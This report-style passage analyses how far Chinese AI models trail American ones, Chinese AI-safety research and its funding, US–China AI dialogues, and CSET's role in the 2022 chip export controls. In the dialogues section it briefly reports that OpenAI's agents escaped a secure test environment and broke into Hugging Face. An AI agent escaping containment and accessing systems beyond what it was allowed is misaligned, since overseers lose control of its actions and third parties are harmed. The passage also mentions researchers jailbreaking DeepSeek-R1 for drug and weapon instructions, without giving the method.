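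For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scores 151.6 in the table Epoch AI published in May. The best American score had stayed near 150 until 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.5. The count starts on that date because Gemini's score is more than one point above Kimi's. Kimi was 153 days behind, or about five months.

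Three days after Kimi's release, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, whose strongest version scores 159.4. Kimi's deficit rose from about six points to nearly eight, but its lag in months hardly changed because its closest American equivalent was still about the same age. A lag in months measures the age of the equivalent model and does not predict how long China will need to reach today's frontier.

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, makes the same distinction using a different index, from the company Artificial Analysis. In June 2026 the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 51, which matched an American model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best American model scored 60.

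Epoch's best-known recent figure is that, since January 2026, the best open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or eight points. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart, also differ by eight points, so the four-month figure probably makes the gap sound smaller than it is.

### DeepSeek and the models of 2026

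American companies developed every model that led Epoch's index between the start of 2023 and December 2025. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with lags ranging from four to fourteen months. The longest lag came after GPT-4, which no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024. If the lag had been two or three years, a Chinese model would have surpassed GPT-4 in March 2025 at the earliest.

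In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI had introduced this kind of model only four months earlier, with o1-preview. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an online forum post, calls R1 the first really capable open reasoning model.

R1 weakened one of Ding's explanations for China's lag. In 2023 he found nothing in China like InstructGPT, OpenAI's method of improving a model with human feedback, and he suspected that much of the necessary know-how was hard to learn from published papers. DeepSeek reproduced a newer training approach within months, though an American company had introduced it first. DeepSeek trained R1 on the H800, a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, *U.S. Technological Containment and the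 Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, 2026).

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-2026, a week after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 37 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Kimi K3 did so well on benchmarks that it seemed to have caught up with the US frontier. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 thought this reading was too simple and that the benchmarks needed a closer look.

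Government testers have also estimated the lag. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated a DeepSeek model in May 2026. A forum thread on the result is titled *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*. One participant took the evaluation to mean that DeepSeek does well on public benchmarks and worse on held-out tasks, which developers have not seen. The participant also raised a less charitable reading that outsiders can't rule out, which is that American models do best on tests only the American government can run.

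Britain's AI Security Institute gave an estimate more favorable to China. According to NDTV, it found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro perform about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. The thread on the American evaluation described the gap as widening in the same year that the British institute found it narrowing.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists further results for particular skills, which are also in the table below.

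| Source | What it compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | Best Chinese and American models, general index | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open and closed models, general index | 3 |
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | Open and closed models, general index | 4 |
| CAISI, May 2026, as the forum thread reports | DeepSeek and American models | about 8 |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 and closed models, another general index | 3.4 |
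| UK AI Security Institute, 2026, according to NDTV | Two Chinese open models and closed models | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open and closed models, reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | about 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber skills | 6 to 7 |

### Why the estimates differ

The estimates differ partly because they are based on different tasks. The shortest lags come from general indices, and the longer ones from tests on cyber tasks and furniture photos and from CAISI's evaluation. One explanation is that developers tune their models for well-known benchmarks, so unfamiliar tests reveal more of the gap. The blog post *The best Chinese LLMs offer* suggests that Chinese models may generalize less well to new tasks, and cites one that scored lower on fresh data. Gradient Flow's *China's AI Strengths Are Real. So Are the Structural Drags Behind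 Them* describes the American advantage in coding agents, which write and run software with little supervision, as large and not closing.

The estimate also depends on the date. The lag grows by a day every day until a Chinese company releases a better model, then drops suddenly. It can also change without a new release, because Epoch revises its scores as new test results arrive. In Epoch's figures from December 2025, no Chinese model had matched OpenAI's o3, so China was about seven and a half months behind at the start of that month. In the revised figures from May 2026, DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, comes within a point of o3, so the same rule gives a lag of roughly four months for the same day.

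Comparing open models with closed ones roughly compares China with the United States, since nearly all leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed. The match is not exact, because OpenAI and Google also publish open models and Alibaba offers some of its strongest models only as an online service. Release dates are also an imperfect guide to when a company had a capability. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025, so counting from the announcement would add almost four months to the lag behind that model.

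For these reasons, a range of about four to eight months is a fairer summary for 2026 than any single figure. Officials could accurately cite the three- or four-month estimates to argue that China has nearly caught up, or CAISI's estimate to argue that the American lead is safe.

### What held up from 2023

Toner, Xiao and Ding were right that the United States would stay ahead and that China would remain short of computing power. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Chinese developers still prefer Western chips, and Epoch AI expects this preference to last for at least the next few years because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

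They were also right that regulation would hold Chinese companies back at first. In *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble*, the German research institute MERICS blames heavy state requirements for China's late start on chatbots. Beijing did not approve the first eight models for public release until August 2023. But the total later reached 117, so censorship was less of an obstacle than the essay suggested. Ding had been more cautious about the April 2023 draft rules, telling Asterisk that the government would probably soften them.

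The claim that China trailed by years rather than months overestimated the lag even for GPT-4, and later lags were shorter.

The essay's main conclusion, that regulation would not hand China the lead, remains untested because Congress has not passed the kind of law the essay called for. The case for it now rests mostly on the idea that Chinese laboratories advance by following American ones. DeepSeek's R1 supports that idea, since DeepSeek followed OpenAI. However, Jin and colleagues found that after the export controls of 2022, Chinese researchers shifted toward methods that save computing power. Some Chinese progress may therefore continue even if American laboratories slow down, which makes regulation somewhat riskier for the American lead than it looked in 2023.

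### Ding's argument about diffusion

Ding also makes an argument that does not depend on the lag. He thinks a country gains lasting power from a technology more by spreading it through the whole economy, which he calls diffusion, than by inventing it first. The resulting productivity gains make the country richer, and it can turn that wealth into military and political influence.

Asterisk's interviewer summarized two of his historical examples. In the late nineteenth century the United States produced few major inventions but was very good at putting European advances such as chemical engineering to industrial use. After the Second World War the Soviet Union had many excellent scientists but struggled to spread their advances through its economy. Analysts who counted only inventions would have misjudged both countries.

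Ding applied this idea to China by comparing two sets of indicators. China scored extremely well on measures of innovation, such as research spending by its top three companies and the ranking of its top three universities. It ranked as a middling power on measures of diffusion, such as businesses' use of information technology and ties between universities and industry. Ding also counted universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, and found about 400 in the United States and about 100 in China. He used this low bar to estimate how widely each country could train ordinary AI engineers, who adapt existing models to particular jobs.

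China has adopted some technologies very quickly, including mobile payments and high-speed rail. Ding explained that these had few established systems to replace, and that consumers need little training to pay by phone. Cloud computing, industrial software and robots spread more slowly because companies must first build up skills and older equipment. He expected AI to follow that slower pattern. His written testimony to the Senate Intelligence Committee in September 2023 cites his research with Allan Dafoe, GovAI's founder, on electricity and AI as general-purpose technologies.

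A university with one conference author counts the same in these indicators as one with two hundred, and a large Chinese university may train many more engineers than a small American one. The figures also predate the spread of chatbots, which workers can use without much technical skill.

Open models are the most important change since then. In 2023 Ding said that open-source methods, which speed up diffusion, were not available to Chinese companies. In 2024 Alibaba released more than 100 open models in its Qwen 2.5 family. By Ding's reasoning, these should help AI spread through the Chinese economy, since companies can run them on their own computers and adapt them cheaply.

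Jin and colleagues measured part of this spread. Developers in China and the United States adopted the main open models at similar rates right after release, but use kept growing in China after it had leveled off in the United States. Around the time of major American policy decisions such as the export controls, developers also made more copies of language-model software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. The increase was small, but much larger for projects associated with China than for American ones. Chinese projects gained 0.143 extra copies each per week, or about one every seven weeks, while American projects gained 0.012. The timing is consistent with the controls pushing Chinese developers toward open models, but does not prove that they did.

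Chinese models have spread abroad too. Chinese and American researchers mention them in papers at broadly similar rates, but American patents hardly mention them. Jin and colleagues suspect that American companies underreport their use of these models because lawyers and procurement officers are wary of Chinese technology.

These figures only partly address Ding's claim, because they describe programmers and researchers, who adopt new software early everywhere, while his claim is about factories, hospitals and offices. A developer who copies a project may never use it at work. Chinese organizations also still use shared cloud services far less than American ones do, as Kendra Schaefer noted when discussing the new five-year plan, and cloud computing was one of the technologies Ding based his forecast on.

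## Research on Chinese AI safety debate and its use in US–China dialogue

Officials can use estimates of China's lag to judge how close the contest is, but not whether the two countries share any fears about the technology. Ding reported in 2018 that Chinese AI leaders disagreed about regulating AI. Since 2023 Concordia AI, the Beijing safety organization, has tried to track that debate in regular reports, and analysts at the Carnegie Endowment have studied how official views changed. Scientists from China and the West have also met to write joint warnings. Over the same years, the American and Chinese governments began their own talks about AI.

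### How Concordia makes its reports

Concordia published its first *State of AI Safety in China* report in October 2023. The next edition, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), explains its method. It covers "frontier" AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models and narrower systems that could do great harm, such as AI for bioengineering. It leaves out autonomous weapons. The Chinese term 人工智能安全 means both AI safety (preventing accidents and misuse) and AI security (protecting AI systems from attack), so a careless translation could make a rule about data protection look like evidence that Beijing fears runaway AI. Concordia excludes most security topics and writes "AI safety/security" where the meaning is unclear.

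To count technical research, Concordia collects papers and preprints to which Chinese authors contributed substantially. It keeps only those that study large models or AI models for science, which excludes many safety papers on smaller models. It sorts the remaining papers by topic, such as alignment (making AI act as people intend), resistance to attack, and tests for dangerous abilities.

Concordia identifies the main research groups from the last two or three names on each paper, since these authors usually guided the work. In the 2024 edition, a group qualified if one such author had at least three papers in the collection. Eight of the 11 groups had a senior author who had won or been nominated for a best-paper award, or who ranked among the most cited 2 percent in the field. Concordia took this as a sign that their safety research would be good, but it is a weak sign because most of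 those honors probably came from other work.

| Period | Safety papers a month | Key research groups |
|---|---|---|
| April to October 2023 | 6 on average | 13, under a looser test |
| The next six months | Nearly 15 on average | 11 |
| June 2025 | About 36 | |
| April 2026 | 57 | 28 |

The 2026 figures come from EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), a news report on Concordia's July 2026 edition. The number of groups dropped early on because the test became stricter. Concordia removed five groups, merged two and added four.

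The rise in papers is real but hard to interpret. The table compares averages with single months, which may be unusual, but 57 papers is nearly four times the monthly average of early 2024, too large a jump for monthly swings alone to explain. The larger problem is that Chinese research on large models of every kind was also growing, so the count would have risen even if safety's share had stayed the same. Concordia's totals show that more people in China work on these problems, but not that Chinese AI researchers as a whole have become more worried. Twenty of the 28 groups are at universities, and one state-backed institute, Shanghai AI Lab, co-authored about a tenth of the papers.

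Concordia uses no numerical test for the other things it tracks, such as laws, standards, company practices and expert statements. Its staff include what they consider significant. Concordia also promotes international cooperation on AI safety, so it has an interest in finding signs of Chinese concern.

But in 2024 it also reported much that weakened the case for cooperation. It wrote that top leaders were promoting faster development and stronger safety "without apparent focus" on frontier risks. When Premier Li Qiang visited a leading Beijing laboratory, the public materials mentioned AI safety only briefly, on a presentation slide. China had issued no new binding rules on frontier AI in six months. Under its first national standard for generative AI security, companies had to check at least 4,000 samples of their training data, and 96 percent of the samples had to comply. The standard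 also listed deception, self-replication and biological weapons as long-term risks, but contained no concrete measures against them.

### Carnegie's studies

Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment have focused on particular institutions and documents. In June 2025 they examined the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which opened that February as China's self-described counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. They noted that Beijing put more emphasis on AI for economic growth after the success of DeepSeek's R1, but Chinese officials and experts had also begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks and international coordination.

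CnAISDA is weaker evidence of commitment than its name suggests. In ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* (2026), Nick Corvino described it as a network without its own staff or budget, made up of people who already worked at Tsinghua University and other institutions.

In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment analyzed a Chinese framework for governing AI safety, written by a coalition of regulators, academics and companies. The framework pairs specific risks with technical countermeasures and calls for a system of safety assessments. It goes further than the 2024 standard, which named long-term risks but proposed no response to them. However, if Chinese AI policy changes with leaders' confidence in the economy, as Singer and Sheehan found, official interest in safety could fade when growth slows or China falls further behind.

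According to Transformer, Matt Sheehan and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of Carnegie wrote that one of the questions Washington asks them most often is who is winning the AI race. They answered that AI itself is winning, because neither country is ready for it. The question suggests that officials consult such experts mainly to learn which country is ahead.

### Who paid

Open Philanthropy's grants to CSET and GovAI are on record, but it is unconfirmed whether donors linked to effective altruism paid for Concordia's reports, Carnegie's China studies or the scientists' dialogues. These projects share the donors' concern with catastrophic risk, but that is not evidence of a grant. In *AI Policy in China*, Kwan Yee Ng, Concordia's head of international AI governance, calls it a "Beijing based social enterprise", a description that does not identify its backers. Carnegie works on many subjects,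 so even a grant to Carnegie would not show who paid for a particular study.

Foreign donors also face legal limits in China. Since 2017 a foreign nonprofit has had to register an office there or work through an approved Chinese partner, under the supervision of the public security authorities. ChinaTalk cites the researcher Shawn Shieh, who found that many Chinese nonprofits went from raising 80 to 90 percent of their money abroad to raising that share at home.

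Corvino estimated that Western philanthropists spend $250 million to $600 million a year on AI safety, while independent safety groups in China have "basically no money". EconoTimes points out that the available figures on Chinese giving do not show how much such groups receive. But if Corvino is roughly right, Western donors can fund research about Chinese safety debates much more easily than Chinese safety research. Most of the safety work that Concordia finds therefore takes place in universities and state-backed laboratories, where researchers have less freedom to pursue questions the government doesn't yet consider important.

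### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

In May 2024 Concordia counted eight China–Western dialogues on AI that had met since 2022. All were either unofficial meetings of experts (Track 2) or meetings that officials joined in a private capacity (Track 1.5). Only two focused on frontier safety. By comparison, the United States and China alone had more than 40 Track 1.5 and Track 2 dialogues on all subjects. Foreign policy and military experts dominated the AI meetings, which included few scientists or people from companies.

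The most prominent exception is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin convened its first two meetings in October 2023 and March 2024. Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Several Chinese industry representatives and leading policy experts attended the March meeting.

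Each meeting ended with a joint declaration. The signatories warned about misinformation, terrorists using AI to develop weapons of mass destruction, and people losing control of AI, which they thought could lead to human extinction. In July 2025 Chinese and foreign scientists signed the "Shanghai Consensus" at a dialogue held alongside the World AI Conference, China's largest AI gathering. They called for red lines that AI must never cross and for research into systems that are safe by design, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*.

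These statements show that some of China's most respected scientists will sign a warning about extinction, which makes it hard to claim that only Westerners worry about it. They do not show how many Chinese scientists agree, because conveners invite people open to the subject. The signatories also do not speak for the government.

### From research to official talks

In November 2023, China signed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI Safety Summit, joining other governments in calling for research on frontier safety. Later that month, President Biden and President Xi met and agreed to set up talks on AI. Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse, gave the first edition of Concordia's report to other people at the British summit. This is a documented case of the research reaching participants in official diplomacy, but it happened too late to explain why Britain invited China or why China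 went.

Concordia also briefed more than a dozen organizations on that edition, and named Brookings, CSIS, Google DeepMind, the Frontier Model Forum (a group of AI companies) and the Tony Blair Institute among them. Any influence on governments would have come through these organizations, and the briefings had no publicly visible effect on the talks that followed.

The American and Chinese governments held those talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Secretary of State Antony Blinken had said in April that they would cover the risks of advanced AI "and how best to manage them". Concordia published its spring edition on the same day as the talks, too late to shape the agenda. The scientists' dialogue had met only twice by then, in the West and in China, most recently in March. Those meetings could have influenced the talks, but no official on either side is known to have credited them.

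In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The research described here is not closely related to that subject, since Concordia excludes autonomous weapons and the scientists' declarations dealt mainly with civilian models. If unofficial contacts helped, the dialogues between foreign policy and military experts are more likely to have done so. The closest grant on record is Open Philanthropy's small award for a working group on military AI, but the similar subject is not evidence that the grant produced the agreement.

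The Trump administration's talks began with less public preparation. In early May 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering official discussions on AI, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side, as Transformer noted. By 22 May, Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported in its headline that the countries had launched a dialogue and that Chinese experts were "cautiously optimistic". Beijing also launched its own forum on 17 July, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a 29-country body based in Shanghai, according to a monthly report from the group Human Rights in China (HRIC 2026).

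Xi visited Washington in late September, and American officials announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The difference matters because "superintelligence" suggests a contest over a future technology, while "AI" can also cover the economic uses that Chinese policy favors.

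In the Trivium China Podcast episode *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, recorded a few days after the visit, Kendra Schaefer argued that China takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. The host still thought it unclear what the dialogue announced in May meant, and expected it to start in November. On 16 November, Liu and Widder (2026) wrote in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* that Trump and Xi were due to meet that week at the APEC summit in Shenzhen and continue the discussion.

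Events probably did more than research to put incidents on the agenda. That summer OpenAI's agents had escaped a secure test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. A channel for discussing incidents directly addresses that kind of event. But the break-in cannot explain the May announcement, which came before it.

Experts' influence is easier to document elsewhere. The Nobel Prize-winning AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton discussed safety privately with Chinese officials in July 2025. Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, warned the same summer that AI could slip out of control by improving itself. Ng and Carnegie's Scott Singer contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which Bengio chairs with Britain's AI Security Institute as secretariat. These links put the researchers in contact with governments but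 don't show what American or Chinese negotiators learned from them.

### Whether Chinese companies do what the statements ask

Skeptics reply that warnings are easy to issue, and the record of Chinese developers is good evidence for their view. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results for only 31 of them (3.6 percent), and just nine had results at or before launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. SemiAnalysis counted only specific results tied to a named model, and companies may have run tests they did not publish. It gave no equivalent figure for American companies, so the share cannot show how far behind China is. Still, it found that no major Chinese developer had published tests of a frontier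 text model covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The latest version of China's safety framework lists AI that deceives its testers as a risk but imposes no duties based on what a model can do.

Researchers at the China Media Project used a simple trick, which OpenAI had blocked long before, to get instructions for making drugs and weapons from DeepSeek-R1 and an Alibaba chatbot (*Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*). They reported that one such trick takes about five minutes, while Britain's AI Security Institute found that some models take up to seven hours to break. The figures come from different tests and models, but the gap is large.

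Incidents at Chinese AI companies are also harder to learn about. Colville points out in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that Chinese rules require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public. American law doesn't require public disclosure either, though OpenAI and Anthropic have voluntarily disclosed several incidents. The Chinese company Z.ai removed its public list of software flaws that its model had found, and now says it will publish findings through state databases.

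Some practical safety work is also under way in China. In March 2026 a new standards group on AI safety held its first meeting, led by Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab. AI Safety in China reports that he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to recognize one another's test results. The standards body's priorities for 2026 include the safety of AI agents. Concordia has also begun testing models. Its results for the first quarter of 2026 showed that safeguards against misuse were improving while protection against loss of control was stagnating. Such tests are better evidence than a count of papers or speeches, and Concordia published results that are not flattering to Chinese companies.

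### Whether speakers are repeating the state's message

Some of what China calls AI safety is political control. HRIC cites a 2026 report that found that Chinese safety and security standards treat departures from the party's line as a risk to remove. When HRIC asked Moonshot's Kimi K3 about Xi Jinping or the events of 4 June 1989, the model changed the subject, although it readily assessed Donald Trump. Concordia's counts therefore depend on separating frontier safety from content control, and anyone who quotes Chinese "safety" rules without making that distinction will overstate the common ground between the US and China.

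Not all experts with state ties repeat the same reassuring message, however. A major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that advanced AI could escape human control but ranked this a medium-to-low priority because it considered such a loss of control unlikely in the near term (AI Safety in China). A state trying to win over foreign safety advocates would be unlikely to choose that ranking. The state newspaper China Daily called the Anthropic chief executive's proposal to slow frontier AI a "self-serving bid for profit". One contributor to a DigiChina forum on Xi's speech at the 2026 World AI Conference was unsure whether the speech would lead to more safety research or tighter control of companies.

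A speaker's closeness to the state is partly an advantage in official talks, because negotiators need to know the government's position. It is a serious weakness only when someone presents the speaker as independent.

### The foreign-influence charge

On 29 April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel at the Capitol on the dangers of AI. Two of the four speakers were Chinese. Zeng Yi heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, and Xue Lan is a Tsinghua professor who advises the State Council and chairs a national committee on AI governance. Xue called the AI race "an inaccurate narrative" and proposed areas of safe cooperation. Conservatives accused Sanders of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials, and Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard.

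The Bitcoin Policy Institute (BPI) developed the accusation in *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026). It argued that Chinese state media were campaigning against American data centers, and that Zeng and Xue had often written for or appeared in the same outlets. Xue had also told one of these outlets that American chip controls were counterproductive. A month before the panel, Sanders had introduced a bill to halt new data centers. BPI concluded that the panel was the culmination of a foreign influence campaign.

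BPI is right that the two men hold official or semi-official positions and that China would gain if the United States stopped building data centers while China continued. But appearing in the same newspaper as an article against data centers is not evidence of a joint plan. BPI traces money from foreign donors and an American businessman in Shanghai to activist groups, many of which oppose data centers or chip controls, but not to the panel. The remarks it quotes from Xue are about cooperation, not a one-sided American halt. BPI also campaigns for more American computing infrastructure, so it has a stake in the argument. It accepts that the two governments may one day have to negotiate on AI safety.

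Bessent's government opened that dialogue within weeks of the panel. Bloomberg reported that by 11 November he was praising engagement with China and expected more talks about AI models. Unlike the officials who negotiate with Beijing, however, scientists in private dialogues do not answer to an elected government. Organizers of those dialogues could address much of the suspicion by publishing the names of their donors and their participants' government posts.

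## CSET staff in the National Security Commission on AI and the Biden administration

Research on China's AI safety debate reached governments mainly through briefings and private dialogues. CSET's research on computer chips reached the US government more directly, because several of the people who did it took jobs in the Biden administration. They worked on the export controls of October 2022, which cut China off from the best AI chips and from many of the tools for making them.

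Two accounts based on interviews describe how this happened. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) draws on more than two dozen current and former officials from the Biden administration and both Trump administrations, and Carnegie Endowment's *Implementing the Biden Administration's China Strategy* (2026) on former officials, most of them anonymous. The accounts agree on most points but are not fully independent, because Carnegie cites The Wire China for part of what it reports about CSET. Davis's *DeepSeek vs Deep State* (2025) is a polemic against the controls, useful mainly for the job titles that CSET alumni held in early 2025.

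### Who moved, and when

Most of the early recruits joined the National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates foreign and defense policy for the president, or the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP).

| Person | Work at CSET | Government post | Latest position on record | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Founding director, while also a member of the NSCAI | From 2021, deputy assistant to the president, overseeing technology policy for both the NSC and OSTP | Chief executive of RAND (February 2025) | Carnegie Endowment, Davis |
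| Tarun Chhabra | Co-wrote reports on controlling chips and chipmaking tools | From 2021, NSC senior director for technology and national security | Out of government by September 2025 | The Wire China, Carnegie Endowment |
| Ben Buchanan | Argued that computing power deserves priority over data and algorithms | In the White House by 2021, as a technology adviser | Out of the White House by February 2025 | The Wire China, Davis |
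| Saif Khan | Led the research on chips and their supply chain | In the White House by 2021; later the commerce secretary's counselor on emerging technologies | Senior adviser to the official in charge of export controls (February 2025) | The Wire China, Davis |
| Emily Weinstein | Studied American investment in Chinese AI | Senior adviser, Commerce Department | Same post (February 2025) | Davis |
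| Will Hunt | Promoted chip controls | Senior adviser, Commerce Department | Same post (February 2025) | Davis |
| Dahlia Peterson | Co-wrote a defense of the controls with Khan | Policy adviser, State Department | Fellow at Voice of America (February 2025) | Davis |

Not everyone in the table could have shaped the October 2022 rules. Davis calls Weinstein an apparent architect of the controls, but her CSET paper on investment didn't come out until February 2023. Matheny left to run RAND in July 2022, before the rules came out. Chhabra was in his post throughout, and several former officials told The Wire China that he was a key architect. Davis also thinks CSET's network probably has other members in government whose names are not public, but his only evidence is that one federal board has no published staff list.

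The Wire China also seems to count Chris McGuire among the CSET alumni, but according to Carnegie he came from the State Department, which had lent him to the NSCAI as its director of research. He then joined the NSC's technology team. CSET was therefore not the only source of people who favored chip controls.

### The commission's report

The NSCAI, which was chaired by Eric Schmidt and had many members from technology companies, published its final report of about 750 pages in March 2021. Transformer quotes the commission as writing that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". The commission also warned that China could overtake the United States as the leader in AI within a decade if current trends continued. This was a conditional forecast about capability, but officials could easily remember it as a claim that America was losing a race.

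The commission proposed more federal money for AI research, a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial suppliers, and tighter export controls on chipmaking tools. Companies represented on the commission could expect to gain from the added spending and the closer ties. Commercial self-interest explains the export controls less well, because they would reduce American toolmakers' sales.

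The commission wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips. It asked the government to work with the Netherlands and Japan toward refusing licenses to export the most advanced lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon, to China. Khan had made nearly the same proposal at CSET.

CSET's research very probably influenced this part of the report, but the commission's staff had other reasons to reach the same conclusion. McGuire told The Wire China that they saw a chokepoint in the chip supply chain, and that the first Trump administration had shown the government had the legal tools to use it.

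Gregory Allen of CSIS told The Wire China that CSET and the commission were the two most influential outside institutions working on possible controls. His testimony is strong because he specializes in export controls and did not work for CSET. Matheny belonged to both institutions, however, so their agreement counts for less than agreement between two separate groups would.

### Why CSET thought chips were controllable

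Buchanan described AI as depending on a "triad" of data, algorithms and computing power. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but advanced chips are physical objects that only a few factories can make, so a government can hope to count them and stop them at a border.

In April 2020 Khan and Alexander Mann explained in *AI Chips* why a country could not just use older or ordinary chips in place of the newest AI chips. AI chips carry out many simple calculations at once, and the newest ones use much less electricity for each calculation. If an older chip used five times as much, a training run that costs $10 million in electricity on new chips would cost $50 million on old ones, and the developer would need many more chips.

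This argument assumes that the buyer cares about cost. Biden's officials later worried that China could combine large numbers of older chips to match the computing power of newer ones, particularly if it could overcome limits on energy and money. Carnegie cites Khan's paper for this point too. The same facts about efficiency led officials to conclude that controls would hurt China and would have to cover more than the newest chips.

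The second part of the argument was that China could not make its own advanced chips without foreign machines. In *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, also published in April 2020, Khan and Carrick Flynn argued that China's chip factories could catch up only if the United States, Japan and the Netherlands kept selling them equipment. In January 2021 Khan's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* singled out two kinds of lithography machine. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, print the finest patterns. Argon fluoride immersion machines, which ASML and the Japanese company Nikon make, are the next best.

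As their title suggests, Khan and Flynn wanted China to continue buying foreign chips instead of making its own. Foreign companies would keep the revenue, and Chinese factories would stay behind. The plan required three governments to act together, since any one of them could supply chipmaking machines that the others withheld. It also assumed China would take a very long time to build the machines itself. Carnegie wrote that CSET and the commission had found that China lacked the expertise to do so, and that the equipment relied on American technology.

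Like the translated chokepoint articles, this research described Chinese weakness and also told officials where to apply pressure.

### CSET's proposals and the October 2022 rules

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, issued the rules on 7 October 2022. They restricted sales of high-performance chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and BIS would refuse license applications by default. They also limited China's ability to develop and maintain supercomputers. CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* (2022) called the policy a "genuine landmark in U.S.-China relations".

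| Point | CSET or commission proposal | October 2022 rules | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking tools | Deny China the most advanced lithography machines | Restricted tools for making advanced chips | Same aim, but the machines that Khan named came from abroad |
| Allies | Act with the Netherlands and Japan | The United States acted alone; the allies agreed in January 2023 | Missing at first |
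| AI chips | In 2020, keep China buying foreign chips; in 2022, set limits by technical characteristics | Set limits by performance, which stopped sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100 | Goes further than the 2020 papers; matches the 2022 one |
| Chips made abroad | Coordinate with allied suppliers | Covered foreign chips made with American technology | Goes further, using a method from the Huawei case |
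| Expertise | China lacks the skills to build its own tools | Restricted Americans from supporting Chinese chip development | Follows from the argument |
| Size of the lead | At least two generations (the commission) | "As large of a lead as possible" | Goes further |

Wilse-Samson reports the restriction on American personnel in *High Technology Competition* and also notes that China had been unable to buy ASML's EUV machines since 2019. One of Khan's two main recommendations was therefore already in effect when he made it, and the other depended on decisions by the Dutch and Japanese governments.

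The rules differed most from the 2020 papers in their treatment of the chips themselves. Khan and Flynn had wanted China to depend on imported chips, which required continued sales to China. CSET's 2022 study of Chinese military chip orders was closer to the final rules, but it too did not recommend a complete embargo.

The other major change came in September 2022, when Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that staying "a couple of generations ahead" was no longer enough. The administration thus dropped the goal the commission had set eighteen months earlier. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* reports that Sullivan described a larger lead as a national security imperative.

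The first rules were also easy to get around. They restricted a chip only if it combined fast calculation with a fast connection to other chips, and Nvidia soon sold China the A800 and H800, which had slower connections. BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by restricting chips based on their total performance and their performance relative to their size.

### How the administration decided

The Wire China reports that CSET alumni and McGuire were told as early as the presidential transition to start work on controls for chipmaking tools. By summer 2021 the NSC's technology staff had settled their approach in an internal strategy paper, which the council's top officials approved. The staff had an initial plan for the first controls by late 2021. According to The Wire China, Biden had signed off by early 2022, but Carnegie describes a longer argument that delayed the final decision.

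The NSC's technology staff believed that AI's abilities would grow with computing power and that computing power would grow exponentially, so small delays imposed early would have large effects later. If American developers doubled their computing power every six months and controls slowed Chinese developers to a doubling every nine months, then after three years the Americans would have 64 times what they started with and the Chinese 16 times, a ratio of four to one. After six years the ratio would be 16 to one.

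This result depends on the controls slowing China's growth permanently and on models continuing to improve in proportion to the computing power behind them. If the controls delayed China by a single year and its growth then resumed at the American pace, the ratio would stay at four to one. Estimates of China's lag in language models do not show the steady widening that this reasoning predicts, but they are an imperfect test because Nvidia's modified chips and rented foreign data centers weakened the controls.

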